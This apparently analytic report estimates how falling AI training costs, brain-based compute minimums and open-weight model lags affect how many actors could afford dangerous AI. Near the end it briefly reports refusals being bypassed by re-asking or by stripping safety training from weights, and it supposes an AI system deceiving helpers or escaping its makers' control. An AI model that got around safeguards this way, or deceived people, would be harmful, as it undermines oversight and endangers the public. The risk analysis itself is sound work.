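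It is also unclear whether the savings persist in large models. Kim and colleagues tested up to 1.6 billion tokens and predict roughly constant savings beyond that. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, are less optimistic. They trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on repeated or paraphrased text and estimated how many fresh tokens each extra token was worth:

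> effective data = fresh tokens + η × extra tokens

The value η is close to 1 for the first few extra tokens and then falls, so the total levels off. At 20 tokens per parameter, their fitted formula implies that repetition can add at most about four times the original data for a 600-million-parameter model, but only about 0.6 times for a 70-billion-parameter model. The second figure is an extrapolation to a model more than a hundred times larger than any they trained, and they did not test groups of models. If the pattern holds, the largest developers have the least to gain from training repeatedly on the same text.

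Xu and colleagues found a smaller improvement that works on top of the stronger penalty. They trained each model on both the normal text and a copy with random tokens hidden, which made memorisation less useful. This helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text, and the benefit was greater in larger models.

### Synthetic text and learning by trial and error

A model can also write new training text. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite each document in a 200-million-token collection up to 32 times. A 300-million-parameter model trained on the original and rewritten documents did as well as it would have with 1.48 times as much real text. Splitting each document into pieces and inserting generated explanations between them raised the factor to 1.80.

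Part of this gain may come from outside the 200 million tokens, since Llama had already learned from a far larger collection. The researchers cite other studies to argue that a model trained only on the original text could produce similar gains, given enough text and compute, but they did not train one. Paraphrasing may also help large models very little. Qin and colleagues' formula implies that it stops helping models of 7 billion parameters or more that already have plenty of data, though they used a weaker model to write the paraphrases.

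In mathematics, programming and games, a computer can often check whether an answer is right, so developers can use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the successful approaches more likely. AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, and AlphaGeometry learned to solve geometry problems from synthetic data alone. These methods need little or no new human text, but someone has to build the tasks and the program that checks the answers. They are harder to apply where checking is slow or subjective, such as judging an essay or predicting the result of an experiment nobody has done.

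Tasks written by experts add a cost that better chips do not reduce. Outsiders can seldom work out how much a developer spends on them, because most companies disclose only the size of their training data. For example, 10,000 tasks that each take an expert ten hours at $50 an hour would cost $5 million, which is more than the compute in the first row of the table. The cost could fall if models learned to write good tasks, or if someone published a reusable collection.

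### What if developers had to pay for text?

Developers have got most of their training text from the web for free. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates what it would cost to pay people to write it again. The estimate assumes that people write 30 words a minute without stopping to think and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. Even so, the text would cost at least ten times as much as training for each of the 64 models studied. The ratio was 300 for GPT-4 and 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3.

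These rates come to about $1.7 billion per trillion tokens. In the earlier example, the 2.1 trillion tokens that minimize spending on compute would cost $3.6 billion. It would be cheaper overall to buy 400 billion tokens for about $680 million and spend $54 million on compute. Even if compute were free, the developer would need at least 296 billion tokens, so the cost floor under this method would be about $500 million. If the fivefold saving that Kim and colleagues extrapolated held at this scale, the floor would drop to about $100 million.

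The wage assumption is deliberately low. At the same rates, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would have cost $85,560 to write, but its publisher spent $32 million on the fifteenth edition. The cost of writing text again is still a poor guide to what its owners could charge, because the text already exists and any number of developers can use the same copy. The owners might sell it to each developer for a small fraction of what it cost to write.

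A law requiring payment could still exclude many companies. Kandpal and Raffel compared their estimates with the revenue of ten organisations that had recently trained large models. The text would have cost eight of them more than 10% of a year's revenue, and three of them more than a full year's revenue. Royalties would lower the barrier to entry, because developers would pay from the finished model's income. Small developers could also use openly licensed collections, which contain hundreds of billions to trillions of words. Those might be enough for the example above, although their contents differ a lot from ordinary web text.

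### What followers get from distillation

Distillation saves followers much of the expense of expert data, because a strong model's outputs contain worked solutions that its developer paid to obtain. Anthropic has accused the Chinese developers MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of training on the outputs of its model Claude. According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, 4 billion would cost $40,000 and 100 billion would cost $1 million.

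Followers still need a base model that has learned from ordinary text. The best-known distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 started from Alibaba's pre-trained Qwen2.5 models. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers also used other improvements, so distillation alone probably reduced the number of tokens needed by less.

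Distillation transfers some abilities better than others. The smallest distilled version of R1, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 83.9% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with R1's 97.3%. On GPQA Diamond, which requires much more scientific knowledge, it scored only 33.8%, not far above guessing, while R1 scored 71.5%. A distilled model may also do well on familiar tests and worse on new problems. Followers who want a model to reason well in many settings usually need to run their own large-scale reinforcement learning, so they still have to pay for some tasks and compute.

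Leading developers could make distillation harder by selling their best models only to selected customers or by keeping them private. Followers would then have to distill from the strongest model still available, such as an older release or an open-weight model, and from any outputs they had already saved. They could keep lowering the cost of capabilities up to that level, but would have to pay for more of the data and experiments needed to go further.

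Restricting outputs also doesn't hide that a capability is possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information about how it worked.

If the leaders stopped improving their models, followers would catch up and then have no better outputs to learn from. They might still improve. In Kim and colleagues' 2025 experiments, a model trained on a mixture of real text and another model's outputs did better than its teacher, even though both were the same size. But nobody has shown that repeating this could replace the data and reinforcement learning behind a much stronger model.

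### Who would a data shortage exclude?

A shortage of public text would mainly limit the richest developers, because only they can use most of it in a single training run. It would exclude few of the developers that follow them, since large public collections already contain tens of trillions of words. A law requiring developers to pay for text would be a bigger obstacle for small companies and universities that obey it, but a hostile government or a criminal group could copy the text anyway. The law would therefore exclude many harmless actors and few of the most dangerous ones.

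Data would be a stronger barrier for a capability that depended on unpublished information, such as the results of difficult biological experiments. The first developer would have to pay for the laboratory work or get access to someone else's results. Small groups might be unable to do either, however cheap computing became. The barrier would last only while the owners kept the data secret and no available model had learned enough from the data for others to copy the capability from it.

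## What does the human brain show about the minimum?

The human brain shows that a physical system can acquire human-level ability with very little energy, and probably with a modest amount of compute. A central estimate is that matching a brain's learning up to adulthood would take about 10^24 FLOP, or roughly $2 million of rented H100 time. The true figure could easily be a hundred times higher or lower, and nobody yet knows how to write the software. The brain therefore gives a rough idea of how low the cost of human-level AI could fall, but not of when or how developers could reach that cost.

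### From 20 watts to 10^24 FLOP

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Over 30 years it uses about 5,300 kilowatt-hours, which would cost about $420 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. This energy estimate is the most certain part of the argument because it doesn't depend on a theory of how brains compute.

Converting a brain's activity into FLOP is much harder. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods. The one he relies on most estimates the computation needed to model the brain's signals. Brain cells called neurons send brief electrical pulses, or spikes, to one another across junctions called synapses, so a simple version multiplies three numbers:

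> FLOP per second = synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × FLOP per spike

In his essay *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell estimates that the brain performs 10^14 to 10^15 operations per second, based on about 2 × 10^14 synapses, one spike per synapse every two seconds and 1 to 10 operations per spike. Carlsmith considers anything from 10^13 to 10^17 plausible.

Another method estimates the computation a program needs to imitate part of the brain, such as the visual cortex, and scales that up to the whole brain. Carlsmith gives this method less weight because neuroscientists are unsure what that part does and how closely the rest of the brain resembles it. He only briefly discusses a method based on how much information moves around the brain.

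The remaining method uses the Landauer limit to set a ceiling. At 20 watts, a brain can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second, so it can't do more FLOP than that if each one erases at least one bit. The ceiling is probably far too high. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert pointed out that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to pass along a single bit.

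Carlsmith concludes that, given the right software, 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough to match the human brain's performance on tasks, and that there is a less than 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. He calls these back-of-the-envelope figures and warns that the experts he met may have leaned towards low numbers.

Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so 10^15 FLOP per second adds up to 10^24 FLOP. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites the same lifetime figure from Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra, but her work draws on his, so it is not an independent check.

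### What a lifetime of learning would cost

An H100 that performs 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, about 40% of its peak, takes 694,000 hours to perform 10^24 FLOP. At $2 an hour, that costs $1.4 million. At October 2026 rents, it costs $1.9 million at the transaction index of $2.74 an hour and $3.1 million at Nebius's list price of $4.50. If the H100 ran at Denain and Wu's 15% to 35% of peak instead, the cost at $2.74 an hour would be $2.2 million to $5.1 million.

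Uncertainty about the brain matters much more than the rent. The table uses $2.74 an hour and 40% of peak.

| FLOP per second | Carlsmith's view | FLOP over 30 years | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | Low end of the plausible range | 10^22 | $19,000 |
| 10^15 | More likely than not enough | 10^24 | $1.9 million |
| 10^17 | High end of the plausible range | 10^26 | $190 million |
| 10^21 | Under 10% chance that more is necessary | 10^30 | $1.9 trillion |

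Developers already use about 10^24 FLOP to train fairly small models such as Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, which doesn't match a capable adult across the range of human work. If Carlsmith's central estimate is right, developers have enough computing power but lack the brain's methods or its training experience.

### Could the minimum be lower still?

Forethought argues that AI software could become about 10^12 times more efficient, using the brain as a halfway mark. The training compute of OpenAI's models grew about 10,000-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Another increase of that size would bring GPT-6 to about 10^29 FLOP, 100,000 times the compute a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning. If each of GPT-6's operations were as useful as one in a brain, developers would have at least five orders of magnitude of efficiency left to gain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses the same comparison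 to argue that language models learn about 100,000 times less efficiently than people.

That projection was probably too high for the GPT-6 that OpenAI released. If the company trained GPT-6 Astra on 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips for 100 days at a quarter of their peak, the run took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or about 500 times the human figure. The length of the run is a guess and the company may have used more chips, but a run of 10^29 FLOP would have taken 100,000 chips about 50 years. The lower estimate reduces how far developers have to go to reach the minimum, but it doesn't change the minimum itself.

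Forethought then adds 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for improvements on the brain. People spend little of their lives in focused study, and much of what they take in teaches them little. They also have to share what they know through language. Evolution searched blindly and had to build with living cells. A computer can apply the same weights in many places, for example to detect edges anywhere in an image, whereas a brain needs separate synapses for each place.

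Brains also seem too large for the amount of data they learn from. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a brain would need about 10,000 times more data than a lifetime provides to make the best use of its computation. This imbalance might waste much of the brain's compute. Suppose a network has 2 × 10^14 parameters, one per synapse, and learns from 10 billion tokens, Cannell's rough count of a person's separate experiences. The corrected Chinchilla formula implies that a network with 3 billion parameters could reach the same loss by training on 70 billion tokens, with about one nine-thousandth of the compute.

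But that result is hard to believe, because developers have trained models of about that size on far more text, and none of them can replace a human adult. Either the formula fails for networks as large as a brain, or two systems can predict text equally well without having equal abilities.

Four orders of magnitude below 10^24 FLOP is 10^20 FLOP, which an H100 could perform in about 70 hours for $190. The upper end of Forethought's range, ten orders of magnitude below, is 10^14 FLOP, which would take an H100 a quarter of a second. With that budget, a billion-parameter network could be trained in the usual way on only about 17,000 tokens, the length of a pamphlet. Learning everything an adult knows with so little computation would take a completely different method, which nobody has described.

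The figures are also very rough. In a discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, one author says he interviewed people about possible improvements on the brain, asked them to guess the gains and had others review the results. He calls these limits "especially speculative". Some improvement on the brain seems likely, since evolution did not select for using as few FLOP as possible, but the evidence for any particular number is little more than informed opinion.

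### What evolution had already done

A newborn brain starts with a layout, learning rules and drives that direct its attention, all selected by evolution over hundreds of millions of years. The figure of 10^24 FLOP includes none of that selection. On this view, a lifetime of learning is more like the final stage of training than the whole process.

This objection matters a great deal for the cost of reaching human-level ability for the first time. If finding a brain-like design took a million trial lifetimes, the search would need 10^30 FLOP and cost about $1.9 trillion at the same rent. The search could cost much less, because engineers can reason about designs and test parts of them separately, while evolution worked only through whole animals living and breeding.

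It matters much less for the cost of reproducing that ability. Once one developer had published the design, others could start from it, just as each baby inherits the results of evolution without repeating it. The inheritance is also small, since the human genome has about 3 billion letters of 2 bits each, or roughly 750 megabytes. Cannell estimates that a brain's synapses store about 5 bits each, or 125 terabytes in total. The genome therefore can't specify most synapses individually, so they must be set through growth and learning. A learning method that fits in a small file could still be extremely hard to find.

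Cannell is less hopeful. In the discussion under *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, he argues that evolution optimised the brain's hardware and learning algorithms over the same period, which leaves limited room for better software. But evolution optimised for survival on a small supply of food. The researcher Steven Byrnes noted in the same discussion that people had to carry their brains around the savannah, which kept brains smaller than they could be in a building. The resulting design may not be the cheapest one to train on chips.

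### Would the brain's methods work on chips?

Some of what a brain does may be difficult to reproduce with arithmetic. Neurons also communicate through chemicals that spread widely, and other brain cells may take part in thinking. Carlsmith assumes only that enough FLOP could produce the same behaviour, not that brains perform anything like FLOP. He thought most of the reasons he found to raise his range were weaker than the reasons to lower it. If his estimate were 100 times too low, a lifetime of learning would cost $190 million, which a large technology company could still pay.

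There is better evidence that the design will be hard to copy from biology. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience techniques to a simple computer chip, which they could observe and alter completely. The techniques revealed interesting patterns but not how the chip processed information.

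Computing power alone has not overcome this ignorance. In 2020, Japan's Fugaku supercomputer could perform about 4 × 10^17 FLOP per second, which is above Carlsmith's plausible range. But developers don't have to understand the brain to match it. They have matched many human skills by training networks that only loosely resemble it, and they may find another efficient design before neuroscientists explain the brain's.

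Memory is a more practical obstacle. A brain stores each connection's strength where it uses it, whereas a chip has to fetch most of its parameters from separate memory. Cannell estimates that a 2021 chip had enough computing power to run a brain-sized network at a brain's slow speed, but less than a thousandth of the necessary memory. Reading every connection's strength once would take almost 3,000 joules, so running one copy of the network at 100 updates a second would draw 300 kilowatts. Over 30 years, the electricity alone would cost about $6.3 million.

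Running many copies together avoids most of this expense, because one fetch can serve them all. About a thousand chips could hold the network and run about a thousand copies, which would cut the electricity cost of each copy to roughly $6,300. Cannell proposes training such a model the same way, with a thousand copies that would gather about 80 years of experience between them in a month. He puts the cost at about $1 million "if we only knew the remaining secrets of the brain". His figure is close to the $1.4 million above because it uses similar assumptions about the brain's computing power.

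The mismatch between brains and chips therefore makes a single copy expensive to run, but it adds little to the cost per copy of running a thousand. At $2.74 an hour each, a thousand chips cost $2,740 an hour whether they run one copy or a thousand.

### Is the brain already near the physical limit?

Cannell argues, mainly on the basis of energy, that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the best any conventional computer of its size could do. If so, AI hardware could not improve much after it matched the brain.

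He begins with the noise that makes real switches use far more energy than the Landauer limit. He then argues that a synapse does the equivalent of an 8-bit multiplication by letting charged particles flow across a membrane. About 100,000 particles must cross for the result to stand out from the noise, which takes about 1.6 × 10^-15 joules. At 10^14 to 10^15 multiplications a second, the brain's synapses need at least 0.2 to 1.6 watts. He adds about 1 watt for sending signals along the brain's wiring, and compares the total with his figure of 10 watts for the whole brain.

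*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply by DaemonicSigil, argues that physics requires none of these losses. A computer can multiply digitally instead of counting particles, which makes the minimum heat for an 8-bit multiplication tens of thousands of times lower. Moving information also has no minimum energy requirement. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and whoever stops it can recover the energy that set it in motion.

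Cannell answered that he meant only conventional computers, which turn their signal energy into heat, and agreed that he should state this more carefully. The restriction weakens the objection, but part of his argument still fails. An ordinary 8-bit multiplier that performs 76 erasures, each at 83 times the Landauer limit, would still need only about a ninetieth of the energy that Cannell assigns to a synapse. The energy used by the wires would reduce that advantage somewhat.

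His figure for the wires also met strong objections. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* describes a contest that invited readers to check his claims. Cannell treats a wire as a row of tiny elements that each copy the bit and lose energy. Byrnes objected that on a short chip wire the voltage rises everywhere at almost the same time, so there is no series of copies. Another entrant calculated the losses in a 100-metre coaxial cable and got about 0.06 × 10^-15 joules per bit per millimetre, less than a hundredth of the minimum Cannell claimed. A thick cable would not fit on a chip, but the example shows that thermodynamics doesn't set that minimum. The contest's organiser, a layman who had once given a talk on Cannell's ideas, became "much more skeptical".

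Critics also questioned whether neurons could be so efficient. A synapse releases about 10,000 molecules to transmit one spike, and the cell then has to pump them back. Cannell replied that a synapse also stores a value and adjusts it during learning, which requires precision. But in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel, another expert Carlsmith consulted, thought it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near the Landauer limit. He noted that cells sometimes use billions of molecules to communicate about 5 bits.

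Cannell may still be roughly right about the chips that companies can build soon. At 10^15 FLOP per second and 20 watts, a brain performs 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. That is about 36 times the H100's peak efficiency, and Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the CMOS limit is only about six times the brain's efficiency. The comparison is rough, because the estimate for the brain could be off by a factor of 100 and the brain's signals are less precise than the 16-bit numbers behind the CMOS limit.

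Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* traces the physical barriers to smarter brains to the noisy chemical signals that neurons exchange. Those barriers would therefore apply only to neurons, and would not set a physical minimum for other kinds of hardware.

The dispute hardly matters for the cost of AI. Byrnes pointed out that even if a server drew a thousand times as much power as a brain, its electricity would cost less per hour than his local minimum wage. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the server's 20 kilowatts would cost $1.60 an hour. Cannell agreed that chip production was by far a tighter constraint than energy. Even if Cannell were right about energy, his own estimate of $1 million for training would support a low minimum cost.

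### One person is not a dangerous system

An ordinary adult can't build a biological weapon or break into a bank's computers, so an AI system that matched one would not necessarily be dangerous. But the benchmark also extends to experts, because a virologist has the same kind of brain as everyone else, and ten more years of training would raise the lifetime compute by only a third.

Some harmful projects require a large team, but a developer could train one system for $1.9 million, copy it, and then pay only to run the copies. Using Cannell's figure of about one chip per copy, running a thousand copies at human speed for a year would cost about $24 million at $2.74 per chip-hour. That is more than ten times the cost of training, so a group that could afford to train the system might not be able to afford to run the team.

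Byrnes argues that even one mind can be enough, because Hitler and Stalin each took over a noticeable fraction of humanity with a single brain. But both men had millions of people to carry out their orders. A lone AI system would first have to persuade, pay or deceive its helpers, or control machines that could do the work.

A dangerous capability could also require much less than a whole human mind. A system that helps someone make a weapon doesn't need to walk, recognise faces or run a household. Nobody has worked out how much of a lifetime's learning such a narrow skill takes, so the brain gives no minimum for it.

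### A possible minimum without a date

The human brain runs on 20 watts, so no law of physics can require a gigawatt data centre for human-level learning. If Carlsmith's central estimate is right, no mathematical law requires more than about 10^24 FLOP either, at least for someone who already has the design. The second claim is weaker because it depends on that estimate and on chips being able to use the brain's methods.

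Estimating how soon costs could fall that far requires evidence from AI rather than biology. Suppose the first training run to match a human adult used 10^29 FLOP. If the compute needed then fell sixfold a year, it would reach 10^24 FLOP after about six and a half years. At twofold a year, it would take almost 17. Neither rate has to continue. Developers could get stuck at 10^26 FLOP for decades for lack of an idea that evolution found, or they could find a method that needs much less compute than the brain does.

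## How many actors could afford a dangerous system?

If everyone had to train their own system, the number of actors able to afford a dangerous one would depend mainly on where training costs stop falling. A cost of $10 million would be too much for almost all individuals and most companies, while most adults in rich countries could afford $1,000. But anyone who can download a trained model avoids the training cost. The best models with published weights are about four months behind the best closed ones, and renting a machine that can run one of the strongest published models costs about $54 an hour. Skills, materials and defences limit misuse more than money does once a published model has a dangerous capability.

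### What makes a system dangerous?

A system can be dangerous because it gives attackers serious help, for instance by turning software flaws into working attacks or helping design a biological weapon. It can also be dangerous because its makers cannot control it. Few people want to carry out a major attack, but any developer could build an uncontrollable system by mistake.

Nobody knows how capable a system must be before either danger becomes serious. Pilz and colleagues point out that a model's error falls smoothly as compute grows, but new abilities can appear abruptly, and developers may overlook a dangerous one until after release. Training can also produce more of an ability than the developer wanted. The Chinese company Z.ai trained its model GLM-5.3 to find security flaws. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the model also got better at turning known flaws into attacks,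 which Z.ai had not intended, and more than doubled its predecessor's score on ExploitBench, a test of that ability.

Some dangerous models might need very little compute. Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general-purpose models, but mention specialised biological tools as an exception. The protein model AlphaFold took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of the compute for GPT-3. At $2 per 10^18 FLOP, that much compute costs $200. If a tool of that size were dangerous, almost anyone could already afford the compute to train it.

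### Why the leaders stay ahead

Pilz and colleagues describe performance as a function of spending:

> performance = f(money spent on training compute)

As computing gets cheaper and algorithms improve, f rises. It then costs less to reach a given level of performance (the access effect), and a given budget buys better performance (the performance effect).

If a capability costs $1 billion today and its cost falls tenfold a year, a developer with $1 billion can build it now, a company with $10 million in two years and an individual with $10,000 in five. But after two years, the leading developer's $1 billion buys as much as $100 billion would have bought at the start. If budgets stay constant, the leader always has 100 times the effective compute of the $10 million company. Heim and Pilz's *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* calls the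 time between a capability's first discovery and its wider spread a "critical period", in which governments and developers can prepare.

Frontier training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020. If the leader's spending grows at that rate, a capability it first builds in year two costs about $12 billion, and the $10 million company has to wait about three years for it instead of two. Secrecy can also lengthen the wait. OpenAI published the design, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023, so followers have to rediscover methods or hire people who know them.

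A richer developer's lead shrinks when better performance stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a richer developer can barely improve on a poorer one. A dangerous capability could have a similar ceiling. If a weaker model can already help someone make a deadly weapon, a better model gives the leader little advantage in that area.

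### When does a lead protect everyone else?

A lead in AI capability protects other people only if defenders can use it to stop attacks, which is easier in cybersecurity than in biology. A leading developer can search widely used software for flaws and get them fixed before weaker models find them. It can also run many more copies of its model than an attacker can, which helps even when both sides have equally good models.

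The lead is largest over individuals and smallest over authoritarian states and irresponsible companies, which could train models much closer to the frontier. Cheaper training mostly adds actors with small budgets, so defences that depend on having a better model should work best against these newcomers.

Defenders may also need powers that people are reluctant to grant. Pilz and colleagues note that a defensive system might need access to sensitive networks and permission to act without waiting for a person. Protecting people from manipulation could mean monitoring their private messages.

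A lead offers much less protection against an uncontrollable system. If the most advanced models are hard to control, defenders cannot safely rely on them. Careful developers might also slow down, which would let others catch up. Even if every leading developer recognised the danger and refused to build such a system, more developers would become able to afford one as costs fell.

Where a single failure is enough for disaster, the number of actors matters a great deal. If each of n actors independently has the same chance p of causing a disaster in a given year, then:

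> chance of at least one disaster = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is one in 100,000, the yearly chance is 0.1% with 100 actors and 63% with 100,000. Real actors differ in their intentions and competence, and many might copy the same faulty design, so the formula is only a guide to how fast the risk can grow.

### From $1 billion to $1,000

Suppose a dangerous system costs $1 billion to train today. The table shows how long the price would take to fall to three lower levels at different yearly rates. A 1.3-fold yearly fall is the slow end of the estimates for chips alone. A threefold fall is close to the estimated contribution of algorithms to the falling cost of running open-weight models. A tenfold fall is near the central estimate for training methods and chips together, and a 60-fold fall is near the top of the estimates based on record-low training runs.

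| Yearly fall in cost | Years to $10 million | Years to $1 million | Years to $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 17.6 | 26.3 | 52.7 |
| 3 times | 4.2 | 6.3 | 12.6 |
| 10 times | 2.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| 60 times | 1.1 | 1.7 | 3.4 |

However fast the cost falls, it ends at $10 million if it stops after a 100-fold drop and at $1,000 if it stops after a million-fold drop. At the slowest rate, governments have half a century before the cost reaches $1,000, and at the fastest they have less than three and a half years.

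The number of actors who could afford a system depends on how many have budgets as large as its price. The next table assumes, without an actual count, that 100 organisations could spend $1 billion on one system and that each tenfold fall in price multiplies the number of possible buyers by ten. The last column applies the formula above, assuming each actor has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster in a year.

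| Price | Who could pay | Assumed number | Yearly chance of a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | Governments and very large companies | 100 | 0.1% |
| $10 million | Medium-sized companies, large universities, very rich individuals | 10,000 | 9.5% |
| $1 million | Many small companies and well-funded groups | 100,000 | 63% |
| $1,000 | Most adults in rich countries | 100 million | Almost certain |

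The assumed numbers could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but the gap between the two possible floors is much larger. At a floor of $1,000, 10,000 times as many actors could afford a dangerous system as at a floor of $10 million. A government could perhaps inspect or license 10,000 organisations, but not 100 million people.

Far fewer organisations have trained such models than could pay for them. Epoch AI lists open-weight models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, OpenAI and Z.ai with estimated training compute of 4.0 to 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. At $2 per 10^18 FLOP, each would cost about $8 million to $12 million to train. Other developers have trained models at least that large, but there are probably only dozens of such developers in total, compared with the 10,000 in the table.

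One reason is that the final run is a small part of the total cost. Final runs took about an eighth of Z.ai's spending on research computing. At that ratio, a developer with a $10 million final run would spend about $80 million on research computing, including the run itself. A developer also needs skilled staff and a reason to compete with companies that already sell better models.

Still, a developer doesn't have to be a very large company. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged it to be probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was only $105 million, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Revenue understates what Z.ai could spend, however, because investors valued the company at about $65 billion a month after the release.

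### How far behind are published models?

The analysis so far assumes that each actor trains its own model. Actors who can download a model's weights don't have to pay to train it, so the relevant delay is the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an equally capable open-weight model.

Several groups measure this delay by finding the first closed model that matched a new open one. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capability index, and its *Open-weight models* includes a separate index for hacking. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a similar general capability index from Artificial Analysis. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and CAISI tests both hacking and general ability.

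| Measurement | Ability | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, best open-weight models from January to May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| Raschka, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 2 months at release in November, 3 months by early December |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
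| Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 in October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

A four-month lag can mean a noticeable difference in ability. The average gap on Epoch AI's index was 8 points, about as large as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The true lag may also be longer than measured. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Raschka notes that companies may have had equally strong private models before they released the ones he counts.

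It is unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, and its later figure was 4 to 7 months. But Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that tighter limits on renting chips and new defences against distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

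Training takes much longer than nine months to become cheap. If training costs fall tenfold each year, a system that cost $1 billion to train would still cost about $460 million four months later and about $180 million after nine months. By then, others may be able to download an equally good model.

A small number of companies, most of them Chinese, decide whether to publish model weights. If the Chinese companies stopped publishing, the delay would grow, but perhaps not by much. By Raschka's measure, the best American open-weight model in early December, Amazon Ergo, was about six months behind, three months further than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

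Theft could remove the delay. Pilz and colleagues write that competitors, states and major terrorist groups might try to steal a leading developer's weights. A thief would get the newest model, including abilities the developer had decided not to release.

### Can developers publish a model without its dangerous abilities?

Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can remove that training. The refusals are also inconsistent. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious hacking requests but never refused on ten tasks that involved building working attacks. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, and AISI got past these refusals by asking again.

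A company that hosts a closed model can monitor its users, ban them or withdraw the model, but it can't do any of this once it publishes the weights. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), a security consultant says hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to get around GLM-5.2's refusals. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Dream found open-source AI agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

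Leaving dangerous material out of the training data might last longer, because a user would have to teach the model what it had missed. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the published version solves 81% of the problems on one of Moonshot's own hacking tests, compared with 90.5% for an unrestricted version.

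That is a small reduction. ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro still scored 74.7 on ExploitBench, well above GLM-5.3's 54.4 but below the 100 of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. General programming skill probably supplies much of what an attacker needs. Z.ai took a different precaution with GLM-5.3, delaying publication of its weights because of its hacking ability. The delay gave defenders more time but did not change the model.

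### What it takes to run the strongest open models

Someone who has downloaded a model still needs a machine with enough memory to hold it. Kimi K3 takes up 1.56 terabytes. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the makers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, lists eight Nvidia B300 chips or eight AMD MI355X chips as the easiest setup. Eight B300s have about 2.3 terabytes of memory in total. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same number of parameters and would take up about 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each, so it should fit on the same machine. ITHome notes that running a model this large on a single computer with consumer graphics cards is essentially impossible.

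The cloud provider Spheron (2026) advertised eight B300s for $53.92 an hour in November. This was a spot price, which is low because the provider can take the machine back at short notice. An alternative, 32 older H100s, cost $70.40 an hour. Serving many users at once takes more hardware. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for that, according to Yotta Labs (2026), another cloud provider.

| Rented hardware | Cost at Spheron's B300 price |
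|---|---|
| 8 chips for a day | $1,300 |
| 8 chips for 30 days | $39,000 |
| 8 chips for a year | $470,000 |
| 64 chips for a year | $3.8 million |

Most adults in rich countries could therefore run one of the strongest open models for most of a day, and a small group could run it for a month. A B300 machine costs about $600,000, which would exclude most individuals but few companies or governments.

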